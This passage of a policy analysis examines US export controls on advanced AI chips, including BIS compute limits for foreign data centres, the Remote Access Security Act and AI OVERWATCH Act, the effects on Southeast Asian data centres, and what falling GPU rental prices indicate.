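The limit is low. Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that it covers almost any AI data centre. The arithmetic supports this, since the limit is equivalent to roughly 300 B200s, which would fit in 38 eight-chip servers. In 2022, OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about ten times as much computing power as the limit allows.

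A low limit makes sense if BIS expects companies to split their orders. BIS counts linked data centres together, but a Chinese developer could still rent just under the limit from ten unconnected operators. It could not easily train one large model that way, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it could run a finished model for its customers or do many small experiments almost as well as before.

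The rule has a larger gap in the United States. BIS controls exports and later transfers abroad, so a Chinese-owned company that buys chips in California, installs them there and lets engineers in Shenzhen use them remotely has not exported a chip. Nanos and his co-authors had pointed to this route, and RiCloud is the kind of company that could use it, though nobody has shown that it does.

### The bills in Congress

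The Remote Access Security Act could close that gap. The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled items through the internet or a cloud service, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the House version. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists the senators behind the companion bill, S. 3519, as Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons.

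McCormick argued in September that BIS had "no authority to require a license" when someone merely logs in to a chip. Two months later BIS required licences for much of this activity without waiting for his bill. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the bill as covering foreign access to computers hosted in the United States, which the November rule does not cover. The bill would also give BIS explicit authority if a data-centre company challenged the rule in court, which is presumably why Nvidia says it supports legislation on remote access.

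The second bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would require Commerce to notify Congress before licensing advanced chips for China or certain other adversaries, and would give Congress 30 days to stop the sale by joint resolution. Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025, and his committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 the following month.

Mast modelled this review on Congress's review of arms sales. Congress has never blocked an arms sale by joint resolution, which the president can veto. The review would probably have more effect by making the administration explain its decisions before the chips leave than by blocking sales. It is aimed at licensed sales, such as those of the H200s, so it would do nothing about RiCloud, a trader in Penang or a data centre in Johor.

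| Measure | Who is behind it | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on Chinese-owned buyers | BIS | Advanced chips exported to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they are | In force; restates a 2023 requirement |
| Affiliates rule | BIS | Companies at least 50% owned by listed parties | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Remote access rule | Treasury and National Security Council, through BIS | Chips in foreign data centres with large Chinese customers | In force since 19 November |
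| Remote Access Security Act | Lawler; McCormick, Wyden, Cotton and Coons | Remote use of controlled chips, including those in the US | Passed the House 369 to 22 in January; needs the Senate |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Mast | Licensed sales to China and other adversaries | Passed committee in January; not law |

Neither bill had become law by early December. The House chairmen want Congress to attach four export control bills to the NDAA, but negotiators do not seem to have published a final text, so it is too early to count either bill as part of it. If they leave the Remote Access Security Act out, the Senate has only a few weeks to pass it separately before it lapses. Its chances in the next Congress look good because it has two sponsors from each party and met very little opposition in the House.

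### What broad rules cost

The November rule affected sales within days. *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) reports that manufacturers including Dell and Supermicro were told to halt shipments to the region. A licence requirement is supposed to let acceptable sales go ahead after a check. While shipments are on hold, it works more like an embargo, affecting a Malaysian hospital waiting for a server as much as a company that rents computing to Alibaba.

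Some sellers are going further than the rule requires. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that chip sellers have told GPU rental companies they will not supply them if any of their capacity goes to Chinese firms. BIS set a limit and promised to consider applications above it. But a seller that misjudges a customer risks a penalty and gains little from a tenant who stays just below the limit, so a blanket refusal is the safe choice. Nvidia's earlier 51% quota for non-Chinese business was milder, but *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) still quotes the complaint that "It will definitely hurt business".

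The losses could be large, since Southeast Asia built much of its data-centre industry for these customers. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked share of capacity in ASEAN countries at 32% to 63%. Garcia Herrero contrasts this with the United States, where the big cloud companies pay for much of the building themselves and self-built data centres made up 48% of live capacity in June. A half-finished data centre in Johor that depends on a bank loan and a Chinese tenant has no such funding to fall back on.

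Washington needs cooperation from the governments that its chip rules are hurting. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On 18 November its government told data centres to comply, which was as much as BIS could have hoped for. But Malaysian customs officers also do much of the work of stopping transshipment, and they will have less reason to put American priorities first if the US never grants the licences. The exemption for American-owned companies will not help, because an American cloud company can have chips delivered to Johor without a licence while its Malaysian competitor waits for one.

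BIS's small export control staff must now find out, for each application, who the buyer's ultimate parent is, how much computing the data centre provides to Chinese companies and whether the site shares work with others. BIS has passed some of this work to exporters and data centres, which must do "robust due diligence" on their customers' direct and indirect owners. But BIS must still decide whether to believe the answers, and C4ADS could not establish who ultimately owned Megaspeed even after a long investigation.

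The remote access bill would extend these checks to American cloud companies. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expects that they will have to verify customers and record individual transactions. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warned that an earlier version would probably limit AI development in the United States as well as in hostile countries. That seems exaggerated if BIS sets a sensible limit, because a customer renting eight GPUs for a week is not a threat. But the bill leaves much of that to BIS, and the limit BIS chose for foreign data centres is not generous.

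These costs are a good argument for fast licences and for a higher limit on customers who are not training large models. They are a weaker argument for returning to blacklists alone, because in the Aivres case blacklists left a blacklisted company's American affiliate free to buy Blackwell chips for years.

### What falling rental prices show

GPU rental prices in Asia were falling by late November. Martindale (2026) mentions this as background in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*, a Tom's Hardware article of 3 December, and links the fall to the United States "shutting down routes to smuggle GPUs to China". This confuses the rental market with the market for smuggled chips. Renting a chip in Malaysia is not smuggling, and a smuggled server in Shenzhen does not compete directly for customers in Johor.

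Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*, gives a better explanation of the price drop, relaying a Bloomberg report of 25 November. Data centres that can no longer count on Chinese tenants are looking for others, and the chief executive of Liquid Compute said that they were "trying to broker it into the US". Deutscher reports that CNBC found an "unusually high" number of Nvidia GPUs for sale after the new rule, including thousands of B300s. Prices fall when a large group of customers has to leave and the chips stay, so the drop is good evidence that Chinese companies rented a great deal of computing in the region and that the rule is making it harder for them to do so.

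Weak demand elsewhere may have contributed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* presents the sudden oversupply as a test of the assumption that demand for Nvidia's chips is unlimited. Falling US prices would not prove that demand is weak there, because brokers are offering Asian capacity to American customers. It would be more informative to know whether prices began falling before Nvidia's quota became public in early November, which would point to a wider glut, or afterwards, which would point to the restrictions.

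The fall does not show that fewer chips are reaching China, and it may lead to more smuggling. Downing had already reported a surge in the black-market price of B300 racks on 9 November, before the rule. If prices keep rising in China while the same chips sit unsold in Malaysia, smugglers can make a larger profit. An owner with loan payments due and no tenant will also be less inclined to question a cash buyer closely.

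Rental prices inside China would be a better measure of whether Chinese developers are short of computing power. In January 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University agreed to rent H200s for about $1.50 an hour each. If a similar contract costs twice as much next spring, the loss of foreign data centres has probably contributed to a shortage. If the price is about the same, Chinese developers have found chips elsewhere.
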